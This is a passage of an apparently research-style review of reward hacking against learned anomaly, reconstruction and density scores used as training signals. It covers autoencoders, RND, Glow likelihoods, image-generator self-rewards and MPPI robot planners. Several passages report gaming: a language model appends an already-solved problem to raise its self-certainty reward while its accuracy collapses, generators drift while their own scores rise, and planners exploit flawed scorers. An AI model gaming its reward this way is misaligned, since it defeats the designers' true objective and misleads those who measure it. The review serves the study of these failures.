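# Reward hacking of learned anomaly and reconstruction scores used as training signals

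## Learned scores of normality and the three ways they are used

Many machine-learning systems contain a model that rates how ordinary an input looks compared with the data the model learned from. People usually use these ratings to decide what to investigate, such as a medical scan or stretch of network traffic with a high anomaly score because it looks unlike the normal ones. Researchers also use the ratings as rewards, which are numbers that another system is trained to increase. That system can learn to raise the rating while getting no better, or even worse, at what its designers wanted, a failure called reward hacking.

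Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) report a case of reward hacking in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. They trained a language model on mathematics problems without an answer key, rewarding "self-certainty" instead of correctness. At each step of writing, a language model gives every word or word-piece in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and self-certainty measures how far those probabilities are, on average, from an even spread. In one run, a frozen copy of the starting model computed the score. Near the 100th training update, the model being trained began to add a second problem, already solved, to its answers. Its self-certainty rose and its answers grew sharply longer, but its accuracy on validation problems collapsed. Presumably the frozen copy gave very uneven probabilities when scoring the solved problem, so adding one raised the average.

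In this case and those that follow, the *policy* is the system that chooses actions or writes outputs, here the language model in training. The *scorer* is the learned function that gives an input or a behaviour a number, here the frozen copy. That number is a *reward* when training changes the policy to raise it. The *true objective* is what the designers want, here correct answers, and the scorer only approximates it. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true objective as $r^*(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, and the scorer's version as $\tilde r(x,y)$. They call the difference $r^*-\tilde r$ the proxy gap, which is negative when the scorer overrates an output. They argue that strong optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data. These are *off-distribution inputs* for the scorer, and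 the numbers it gives them may mean very little.

### How four of the scores work

The most common anomaly score comes from an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an input and rebuild it. The encoder $g$ turns an input of $n$ numbers into a shorter code, and the decoder $h$ turns the code back into $n$ numbers. The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the input and its copy:

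$$A_{\text{rec}}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat x_j)^2,\qquad \hat x=h(g(x)).$$

Training an autoencoder on normal data lowers its reconstruction error on normal data. Engineers then assume that it will reconstruct anything else poorly, and they rely on that assumption in industrial inspection, intrusion detection, medical imaging and video surveillance. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that the assumption can fail, because an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct some inputs far from all its training data.

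A density model gives each input a probability, and the anomaly score is the negative logarithm of that probability. Researchers often write such a model with an energy function $E$, which is low for likely inputs:

$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z},\qquad A_{\text{den}}(x)=-\log p(x)=E(x)+\log Z.$$

The constant $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-E}$ over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities total one. $Z$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for every input, so inputs can be ranked by likelihood using their energies alone. *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) uses this form to describe inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. The energy of a sequence of actions is a learned cost summed over its steps, and estimating $Z$ is the main computational burden of fitting the model.

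Denoising error comes from image generators that work by removing noise. The experimenter takes a finished image $z$, in the compressed form that the generator uses internally, and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$ at a level $t$. The network $v$ receives the noisy version and the text prompt $c$ and predicts a target $u$, which the experimenter can calculate because both the image and the noise are known. The score is the squared miss, averaged over noise levels and random draws:

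$$A_{\text{dn}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\,\lVert v(z_t,t,c)-u(z_t,z,\varepsilon)\rVert^2,\qquad z_t=\alpha_t z+\sigma_t\varepsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of image and noise. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, use the negative of this quantity as a reward, so that an image earns more when the generator's own denoiser handles it well.

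The fourth score looks odd at first. Random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced, starts from a target network $f$ with random weights that never change. A second network $\hat f$, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on some set of data. The score is the predictor's error:

$$A_{\text{RND}}(x)=\lVert \hat f(x)-f(x)\rVert^2.$$

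The target's outputs are meaningless, but the predictor tends to match them only near inputs on which it has trained. Burda and colleagues tested this by training predictors on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of examples of another digit. The error on unseen images of that other digit fell as the number of examples grew. Ordinary gradient training did not learn the target exactly in their tests, although a good enough training algorithm could, which would make the score zero everywhere.

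Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the method, the error is zero everywhere in the support of the training data, meaning wherever such data can occur. They point out that an input outside the support can also have zero error, and so wrongly pass as normal, if it happens to line up badly with the random target. Averaging over many random targets makes that less likely.

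### High anomaly as a goal, low anomaly as a goal

Whether a high anomaly score is desirable depends on how the score is used. Burda and colleagues wanted to reward novelty, because a policy that acts at random may never find any points in games where they are rare. They added the RND error to the game's own reward at each step. The predictor trained on the policy's own experience, so the bonus for a place shrank as the policy visited it more often. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, this policy averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same training algorithm without the bonus.

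Imitation methods reverse the sign, rewarding low anomaly. Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *From Novelty to Imitation*, train the predictor only on an expert's transitions from one state to the next and give the policy a reward of $-A_{\text{RND}}$, so that familiar transitions receive the most. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues use $e^{-\sigma A_{\text{RND}}}$, which lies between 0 and 1, and choose the constant $\sigma$ so that the expert's own behaviour receives close to 1. They also try an autoencoder's error in place of $A_{\text{RND}}$. Some methods for learning from logged data likewise favour low anomaly by penalising unfamiliar actions, a technique called "anti-exploration". *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) refines RND for both exploration and anti-exploration. It starts from a defect in the original RND, whose bonuses differ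 from state to state before any training, solely because of the random weights.

The sign of the score in the reward determines which of the scorer's errors a policy will run into. A policy rewarded for high anomaly seeks out inputs whose score stays high. Burda and colleagues compared RND with an older bonus, the error in predicting the next observation. With that bonus, the policy averaged 400 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and by the end of training it was moving back and forth between two rooms. The experimenters had set the game to repeat the previous action at random moments, so near a doorway the next room was unpredictable and the bonus stayed high. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the thought experiment of a curious agent stuck in front of a screen of static. RND avoids it because the target's output depends only on the current observation. However, once the RND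 policy had collected the points it could reliably get, it often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens because dangerous states are hard to reach and so stay rare in the policy's experience.

A policy rewarded for *low* anomaly has the opposite weakness. Static and doorways don't harm it, but bad inputs that the scorer rates as normal do. Chaudhary and Behera defend their reward with a theorem stating that RND error is higher on average over a broad set of transitions than over the expert's. A higher average does little to stop a policy from finding individual bad transitions with low error. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that some group of non-expert transitions has high error and then treats all non-expert transitions as if they did. If the others had errors near zero, the broad average could be lower than the expert's.

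### Monitor, filter and reward

A score can be used in three ways, which differ in how they affect the inputs that reach the scorer. A *monitor* raises an alarm but does not change the policy. The policy produces each output as often as it would without the scorer, so the scorer's error rate on ordinary outputs is a fair guide to its error rate in use.

A *filter* uses the score to accept or reject the finished outputs of a policy that has not trained on it. Selection favours high scores, including those that are high by mistake, so the accepted outputs no longer have the frequencies at which the policy produced them. But a filter can only choose among outputs that the policy happened to produce. Self-certainty has also been used as a filter. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which it picked good answers out of a batch of candidates and did so better as the batch grew.

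A score used as a *reward* changes the policy, so after each update the scorer receives outputs that its earlier scores helped produce. An output that the original policy would have produced once in a million attempts can become the usual one. A monitor becomes a reward, whatever developers call it, if they keep retraining the policy until the monitor stops raising alarms.

Suppose, for example, that a policy can produce 10,000 different outputs, each with a true value between 0 and 1. The scorer is exactly right about 9,999 of them. The last output has a true value of 0, but the scorer gives it a 1, slightly more than it gives any other.

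Suppose we test the scorer on randomly drawn outputs that were held out of its training set. Each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the mistake, so a test with 1,000 draws will find it less than 10% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 30,000 draws. The average error over all outputs is 0.0001, which most people would call excellent. If the scorer is used to monitor randomly produced outputs, it will be wrong once in 10,000 cases. If it is used as a filter that keeps the best of 100 random outputs, it will return the worthless one about 1% of the time. If a procedure maximises the score, it will return the worthless output every time.

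The example is extreme in two ways. Real scorers make many moderate errors, and real training often stops at a decent output before reaching the highest score, so it may never find an isolated error with nothing leading up to it. But the general point has been proved. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show that a learned reward can have low error on the data distribution and still produce a policy with large regret, meaning a policy far worse than the best available. They attribute this mainly to the shift in distribution that optimisation causes. They also prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret, although no single level of error is low enough in every case. For example, with 10,000 equally likely outputs, an average error of 0.00001 means that no output can be off by more than 0.1. With a million outputs,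 the same average allows ten to be as badly misjudged as the worthless output in the example above.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what a proxy would have to be like for hacking to be impossible. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ under the true objective and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total under the proxy. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies with

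$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

If no two policies are ranked in opposite ways like this, the proxy is *unhackable*. Their main result applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, which roughly means that the set includes some policy along with every small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable proxy either gives all policies the same value or ranks them exactly as the true objective does. Examples are the set of all policies that choose actions by the current state alone and the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies that differ from the true objective always exist.

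The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of a single pair of policies, even if training would never move from one to the other, and a hackable proxy need not be hacked in practice. In their household example, a robot can clean three rooms that matter equally to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, while the owner prefers the reverse.

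Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find this standard too restrictive to be useful and propose a looser one. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reward training. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy already achieved. This definition suits learned scores because a scorer that generalises properly on familiar data will pass the correlation test, and problems arise only when the policy moves outside that data. The example of the 10,000 outputs also meets the definition. If the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the base policy picks at random, the correlation is above 0.999, but maximising the proxy lowers the true reward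 from the base policy's average of 0.5 to 0.

### Frozen and co-trained scorers

A *frozen scorer* stays the same while the policy trains against it, whereas a *co-trained scorer* is updated on the policy's outputs during training. A co-trained scorer may be safer because it can adapt as the policy's outputs change, and the experiment with the appended problems supports this. When Zhao and colleagues let the current policy compute its own self-certainty, the exploit did not appear. A three-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 63.6% for a reward based on correct answers.

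Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, where they rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority answer among its own attempts. When the majority answers were recomputed as the model changed, training tended to collapse, because agreeing on a wrong answer earned the same reward as agreeing on a right one. Training stayed stable, with comparable performance, when the researchers computed the majority answers once from the starting model and stored them. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a stored answer is a much narrower target than a frozen scorer that will rate any text. Appending a solved problem raises a confidence score but doesn't make a final answer match the stored one.

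Chen and Pan ran the most careful comparison. Their generator has one pathway for understanding images and another for making them, and they used the first to reward the second. They tested a semantic scorer, which rates how well the image matches the prompt, and the denoising error described above. Each scorer was either frozen or shared trainable weights with the generator, in which case every update to the policy also changed the scorer. Their *independent scores*, which the policy does not train against, came from three outside models of human preference and from benchmarks such as GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts.

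| Scorer | Weights | Change in GenEval (points) | Median diversity of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

With the semantic scorer, the policy's own score rose and the outside panel's fell, whether the scorer was shared or frozen. Sharing made the damage worse because it also degraded the scorer. On Chen and Pan's fixed set of paired good and bad images, the frozen scorer's ability to rank them stayed at 0.812, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the shared scorer's fell to 0.630. Freezing prevents that decline, but a frozen scorer becomes less reliable as the policy drifts. Its correlation with the outside panel's score fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Updating the scorer on new images it had labelled itself brought only brief recoveries, each weaker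 than the last, which is unsurprising because such labels add no evidence about the true objective.

The hacked images looked ordinary. A cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. The images' likelihoods were well within the range of the original generator's outputs, so a detector of unusual outputs would have missed them. This is evidence against the view that hacking always happens off-distribution, and it limits what any score of normality can catch.

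Denoising error was the only one of the four anomaly scores tested in the experiment, and using it as a reward barely lowered the GenEval score. The result in the last column of the table is worse. Rewarding images that the denoiser handles easily seems to have narrowed the range of images the policy produces, which GenEval can't measure because it only checks each image against its prompt.

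## Autoencoders that reconstruct inputs far from their training data

A simple example with two numbers per input shows how an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct points far from its training data. Suppose that the normal data lie near the origin along the line $x=y$, with a standard deviation of 1 along the line and 0.1 across it. An autoencoder that compresses each point to a single number does best by projecting it onto the line, so the copy of $(x,y)$ has both coordinates equal to $(x+y)/2$. The squared error, before any averaging over the two coordinates, is

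$$\left(x-\frac{x+y}{2}\right)^2+\left(y-\frac{x+y}{2}\right)^2=\frac{(x-y)^2}{2}.$$

The autoencoder reconstructs the nearby point $(1,-1)$ as $(0,0)$, so its squared error is 2, which is 200 times the average for the training data. The error depends only on distance from the line, so the autoencoder reconstructs the distant point $(1000,1000)$, which is on the line, with an error of 0. Nearly every training point has a higher error than that because it lies slightly off the line.

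### From principal components to deep networks

Bouman and Heskes call this failure out-of-bounds reconstruction. They assume a training set without anomalies, so contaminated data can't be the cause. Their proof starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Write each input as a row vector $x$, measured from the data's mean, and let the columns of $V$ be the first $d$ principal directions, which have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other. The code is $xV$ and the copy is $\hat x=xVV^\top$. Now choose any $d$ numbers $c$ and build the input $a=cV^\top$. Because $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix,

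$$\hat a=cV^\top VV^\top=cV^\top=a,$$

so the error is 0 whatever the size of $c$. Inputs of this kind fill a flat sheet with no edges, which in the example above is a line. To get far from every training point at once, start at the outer edge of the data's projections on the sheet and keep moving outward. The distance to the nearest training point grows without limit while the error stays at 0.

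Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that a linear autoencoder trained to the optimum has encoder $VC$ and decoder $C^{-1}V^\top$, where $C$ is some invertible matrix. These multiply to $VV^\top$, as in PCA, so the same inputs have zero error. Extra linear layers don't help, because they multiply into a single matrix.

Practical networks put a non-linear function after most layers, usually the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0. For these networks, Bouman and Heskes prove only that a ReLU autoencoder trained on points exactly on the diagonal can use a bias large enough to keep its hidden unit switched on. It then behaves like the projection above and reconstructs $(c,c)$ for any large $c$. For other datasets, they offer a plausibility argument. They argue that beyond the edge of the data, moving further out no longer switches any unit on or off, so the network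 is linear there and may keep reconstructing points well along a line it already reconstructs well. They note that the encoder and decoder may not match in that region, in which case the error rises again with distance.

They then trained small autoencoders with a one-number code on two-dimensional datasets of 100 points per cluster. With ReLU units and a single cluster, the autoencoders reconstructed points well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower error than over much of the area the data occupied. These low-error regions outside the data were larger for banana-shaped data, and with two clusters, one appeared in the gap between them. Sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at extreme inputs, removed the regions that extended far from the data but still left a strip of low error between two clusters. Deep networks with sigmoid units are also harder to train, which is why most networks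 use ReLUs.

Bouman and Heskes ran the image test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code. A code that small rules out a common explanation, that the network learns to copy whatever it receives. After training on the digits 4, 5 and 7, they stepped through a grid of codes, decoded each one into an image, and fed the image back in to measure its reconstruction error. One image from outside the area of the training codes shared some strokes with the digits but was not a digit. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47, about 600 times as much. When they used 0 and 1 as the normal digits, they found a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61 for the training images.

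Not every low-error region is a fault. One at the edge of the 1s decoded to a slanted 1, which a user would want the detector to accept. The failures depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and some regions vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Bouman and Heskes show that the failure occurs in ordinary image models, but they do not estimate how often trained networks have it.

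### The Normalized Autoencoder

*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) describes a plain autoencoder, trained on MNIST, that also reconstructed blank images, characters from other alphabets and fragments of digits. It failed on a picture of a shirt, so it wasn't copying everything. One remedy, which the paper implements in its Normalized Autoencoder (NAE), is to look for inputs with low reconstruction error during training and teach the autoencoder to reconstruct them badly.

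They use the reconstruction error $\ell(x)$ as the energy in a density model:

$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-\ell(x)/T}}{\Omega}.$$

The temperature $T$ sets how quickly the density falls as the error grows, and $\Omega$ is the constant written as $Z$ in the previous section. Training maximises the density of the normal data. In each update the weights $\theta$ move against the gradient

$$\frac{1}{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x')\big]\Big),$$

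which lowers the error on normal data and raises it on samples $x'$ from the model's own distribution. Those samples are mostly low-error inputs, since low error means high density. An outlier that the autoencoder reconstructs well should therefore turn up among them, and the update then spoils its reconstruction.

In the two-dimensional example, the plain projection can't be a model of this kind because its error is 0 along an endless line, which would make $\Omega$ infinite. Yoon and colleagues' formula for linear autoencoders, with $T=0.02$, gives an exact fit to the example data when the autoencoder keeps 90% of a point's position along the line and none of its position across it. The autoencoder then reconstructs $(1000,1000)$ as $(900,900)$, with a squared error of 20,000, while $(1,-1)$ still has an error of 2. The average error on normal data rises only from 0.01 to 0.02.

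For a deep network there is no such formula, and Yoon and colleagues have to draw the samples by search. They use Langevin sampling, which repeatedly moves an input downhill on the reconstruction error and adds a little noise:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\lambda\nabla_x\,\ell(x_t)+\sigma\varepsilon_t.$$

The step size $\lambda$ absorbs the temperature. With suitable settings, the procedure would sample the model's distribution correctly if it ran forever, but runs during training have to be short, so the starting point matters. Contrastive divergence, a popular method, starts from training points and takes a few steps. In a two-dimensional test, it never reached a false density peak away from the data, so it left the peak in place. Yoon and colleagues instead first search for codes that decode to low-error inputs, then continue from the decoded inputs. This is close to repeating Bouman and Heskes' grid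 search at every training step.

They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random outlier gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal input. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC near 0 means that outliers almost always get lower scores than normal inputs. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Training data | Outliers | Plain autoencoder | NAE |
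|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of the MNIST digits | The tenth digit (average over all ten) | 0.677 | 0.955 |
| MNIST without the 1s | The digit 1 | 0.131 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.175 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform grey images | 0.006 | 0.963 |

These results on small images were strong for 2021, but they depended on the search. An NAE trained with contrastive divergence instead averaged 0.679 on the held-out digits, no better than the plain autoencoder.

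The search is also the slowest part of training. Each sample takes dozens of steps, and each step requires several backward passes, one of which takes about as much compute as a normal training step. One pass through MNIST took ten minutes on a Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor, so the experiments' 50 passes would take more than eight hours for images of 28 by 28 pixels. Scoring a new input takes no more compute than with a plain autoencoder.

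Starting the search from the decoder's outputs is sound in principle, because any input with low error lies close to its reconstruction, which is itself a decoder output. But a short search over codes may miss some low-error regions, and training does not correct the ones it misses. The design of the code also matters. In a test with 9 as the outlier digit, AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.662 when Yoon and colleagues replaced codes on a sphere with unbounded ones. With only four numbers in the code, the NAE did worse than the plain autoencoder (0.550 against 0.748).

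The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, used autoencoders to look for unusual sprays of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They describe NAE training as numerically unstable and report a failure mode that can itself make the autoencoder reconstruct outliers well. Their version minimises the Wasserstein distance between the sampler's output and the training data, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. It trained stably and separated many kinds of simulated signal that a standard autoencoder missed, but it still relies on a sampler with a limited number of steps.

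### High likelihood for foreign data

Density models are normalised by construction, but many still assign high likelihood to inputs far from their training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a reversible network that gives every image an exact density, on CIFAR-10. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464, while SVHN images of house numbers, which were absent from the training data, averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 pixel values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical SVHN image roughly $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

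A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits. Uniform images scored best on the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589. Two other families of density model also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

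Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the result to a difference in variance. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but house-number images vary less around them, which by their explanation puts these images nearer the peak of the density. For a simplified version of Glow, they derived an approximation in which the lower-variance dataset gets the higher likelihood regardless of the network's weights. Reducing the contrast of images also raised their likelihood, as the explanation predicts.

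Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested this by adding faint noise to the house-number images. The noise raised pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. That increase implies noise of less than two grey levels out of 255. Yet the likelihood of the noisy images fell below that of CIFAR-10, so variance can't be the whole explanation.

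Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a dataset is, does better. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) develops this account, and Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on it. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the foreign one and $p_\theta$ the model. The average advantage of normal data in log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta]=D(Q\|p_\theta)-D(P\|p_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P),$$

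where $H$ is entropy and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when a model matches a distribution and positive otherwise. Even if the model fits $P$ perfectly, the right-hand side can be negative when $Q$ has much lower entropy. Faint noise adds little variance, but it adds a lot of entropy when it affects 3,072 numbers independently. When Kim and Yoon added noise to house-number images, detection improved steadily and became nearly perfect at a standard deviation of about 0.01.

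The formula doesn't show whether the fault lies in likelihood itself or in the models. Sometimes it lies in likelihood. For example, a standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but its samples lie about 55 units away, so a perfect density model would rate the centre as more normal than any sample it was likely to produce. For house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, however, Yoon and colleagues point out that a classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, which suggests that they don't overlap. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then give house numbers a density of zero, and $D(Q\|p_\theta)$ would be infinite. On that view, real models fail here because of how they spread density outside the data, and the NAE's results support this explanation.

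In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) suggest that images from outside the training distribution share low-level features with the training images, such as edges and smooth patches. They therefore expect a VAE to assign such images high likelihood, and propose a score that requires an input to look normal at every level of features.

### Whether newer scores avoid the failure

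Lu and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 test images by their density under several kinds of model and compared these rankings with how well JPEG compresses each image. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.58 for I-JEPA, a network trained to represent images rather than generate them. DINOv2, another such network, showed no clear pattern on enlarged CIFAR-10 images but followed the trend on larger photographs.

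They then trained models on a single picture, the CIFAR-10 training image with the lowest density under the original models. iGPT, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, still ranked the test images almost as before, with a correlation of about 0.95. The correlation was above 0.8 for Glow, but only 0.13 for PixelCNN++, another pixel-by-pixel model. The training data contained no simple images, so such images can't explain why iGPT and Glow assign high density to simple images.

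A better density model also does not reliably make a better detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports an experiment in which making a density model fit image features progressively worse steadily improved detection. In the same paper, the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, performed badly at detecting foreign images. That loss is a form of the denoising error introduced in the previous section. The underlying argument is that detection requires comparing the density of normal data with the density of outliers, and the first provides no information about the second.

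Density models can detect unfamiliar images better when trained on features instead of pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels gave images of house numbers higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. They then trained diffusion models on the outputs of existing image encoders, with ImageNet photographs as the normal data. Average AUC over four sets of foreign images was 0.93 with the DINOv2 encoder and 0.64 with the MAE encoder. With DINOv2, measuring the distance to nearby training features did equally well, so the encoder seems to account for most of the performance. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the DINOv2 version also accepted 32% of the foreign ones.

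Kim and Yoon's fix also depends on an encoder. Before scoring an image, they add noise to it, and they add more if its features in a pretrained network differ from those of the stored training images. This restored the expected order of likelihoods on ten pairs of datasets. The method worked about as well when they gave the density model only the noise, so the information about whether an image was foreign must have come from the pretrained network. Someone trying to beat this detector could ignore the density model and look for an image whose features resemble those of normal images.

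### Test accuracy and reachable regions

A detector's accuracy on a test set depends on which outliers the testers chose. In the two-dimensional example, with the alarm set to go off for 5% of normal points, the plain projection catches 91% of outliers scattered evenly over a square running from −3 to 3 on both axes. If the square runs from −1,000 to 1,000, the projection catches 99.97%, because the undetected strip around the line fills a smaller share of a larger square. The detection rate rises even though the strip now includes points a thousand units or more from the data.

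An optimiser's behaviour around that strip depends on where it starts and what else it is rewarded for. If the reward is the negative of the error, a search that starts at $(1,-1)$ moves straight to the origin, which is harmless, but one that starts at $(1000,998)$ stops at $(999,999)$ with a perfect score. If the reward is instead $s$ minus the squared error, where $s$ is the distance travelled outward along the line, the search moves outward forever. Under the normalized version, the error along the line is $0.01s^2$, so the search stops only at $s=50$, fifty standard deviations from the centre of the data. A score can detect distant outliers almost every time and still be too weak a penalty to keep a policy near the data when the policy gains by leaving.

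Density models are easier to exploit, because an optimiser doesn't need to find a rare input that the model wrongly scores well. Nalisnick and colleagues' contrast experiment suggests that making almost any image blander raises its score, so an optimiser can start from an ordinary photograph and improve the score step by step until the image is uniform.

Reconstruction error has a milder form of the same bias even among normal inputs. *ARES* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2022) trained an autoencoder on all ten digits and found much lower errors for 1s than for most others. An error of 0.06 would be high for a 1 but low for an 8. The paper corrects for this by comparing each input's error with the errors of similar training inputs. Without such a correction, a policy rewarded for low error could improve its score by writing only normal 1s. The loss of diversity that Chen and Pan saw when they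 rewarded low denoising error may have a similar cause.

Bouman and Heskes advise users to search for well-reconstructed anomalies before trusting an autoencoder, using gradient methods when the latent code has too many dimensions for a grid search. If the score will be used as a reward, this is a better test than a fixed set of outliers, because training a policy is also a search for high scores. Even if the users' search finds no such anomalies, policy training may still find some, because it may search for longer and from different starting points.

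## A robot planner that searches against a learned score

A robot planner also searches for high scores, and its designers can set how hard it searches. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, varied this setting and measured the effect on the true objective. Their scorer learns from comparisons between pairs of robot motions and predicts which motion a person would prefer, so it is not an anomaly score. But the experiment isolates the effect of search unusually well because its simulator computes the true return, the total true reward over an episode.

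### Sampled plans and a temperature

The planner starts from a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded robot behaviour. At each time step it takes the next 20 actions that the cloned policy would choose and makes 256 noisy copies of this plan. The simulator plays out each copy, and the scorer's ratings over the 20 steps add up to a learned return $\hat J_i$ for plan $i$. The planner then gives the plan a weight

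$$w_i\propto e^{\hat J_i/\lambda},$$

and the robot carries out the first action of the weighted average of all the plans. The planner starts again from the new state. Engineers call this method model predictive path integral control, or MPPI.

The temperature $\lambda$ sets the strength of the search. When it is very high, all plans get the same weight and the scorer has no influence. As it approaches 0, the top-scored plan gets all the weight. Bakshi and Bose call $\lambda=3$ gentle search and $\lambda=0.01$ hard search. The scorer works as a filter here, since nobody trains the cloned policy on it. But it filters up to 200 times in an episode, and each choice affects the state in which the planner makes the next one.

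Each scorer is a small network trained to give the higher total to whichever of two short motions the labeller preferred, with a tie counting as half a preference each way. Bakshi and Bose held out a tenth of the pairs to measure accuracy. For two simulated runners, HalfCheetah and Hopper, they used 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers, who agreed with the true ranking on 73% and 64% of pairs respectively. For a simulated robot arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window, they used comparisons from a noisy program that agreed with the true ranking on 86–88% of pairs. Bakshi and Bose also labelled drawer and plate pairs themselves, watching the two clips side by side in random order. On the drawer, they matched the true ranking on almost 98% of the pairs where they stated a preference.

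### True return under harder search

The table gives average true returns. The "perfect scorer" is the true reward itself, used in the same planner.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 program labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
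| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 program labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

On HalfCheetah, harder search lowered the true return from 480 to 262 with the learned scorer and raised it from 884 to 980 with the perfect one. The planner and the simulator were the same in both cases, so the learned scorer must have caused the loss. Hopper is less clear, because the return also fell with the perfect scorer, from 575 to 396. Under hard search the robot usually fell over before the end of the episode, and planning 20 steps ahead is too short a horizon to predict that.

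The scorer trained on human labels performed worst, even though its held-out accuracy of 0.97 was the highest in the experiment. With gentle search the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but at every temperature of 0.1 or below it never did. The cloned policy, which used no planner, opened it every time. In a recorded episode, the hand pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. With the scorer trained on the program's labels, the hand moved to a corner of the workspace that the training data didn't cover and stayed there.

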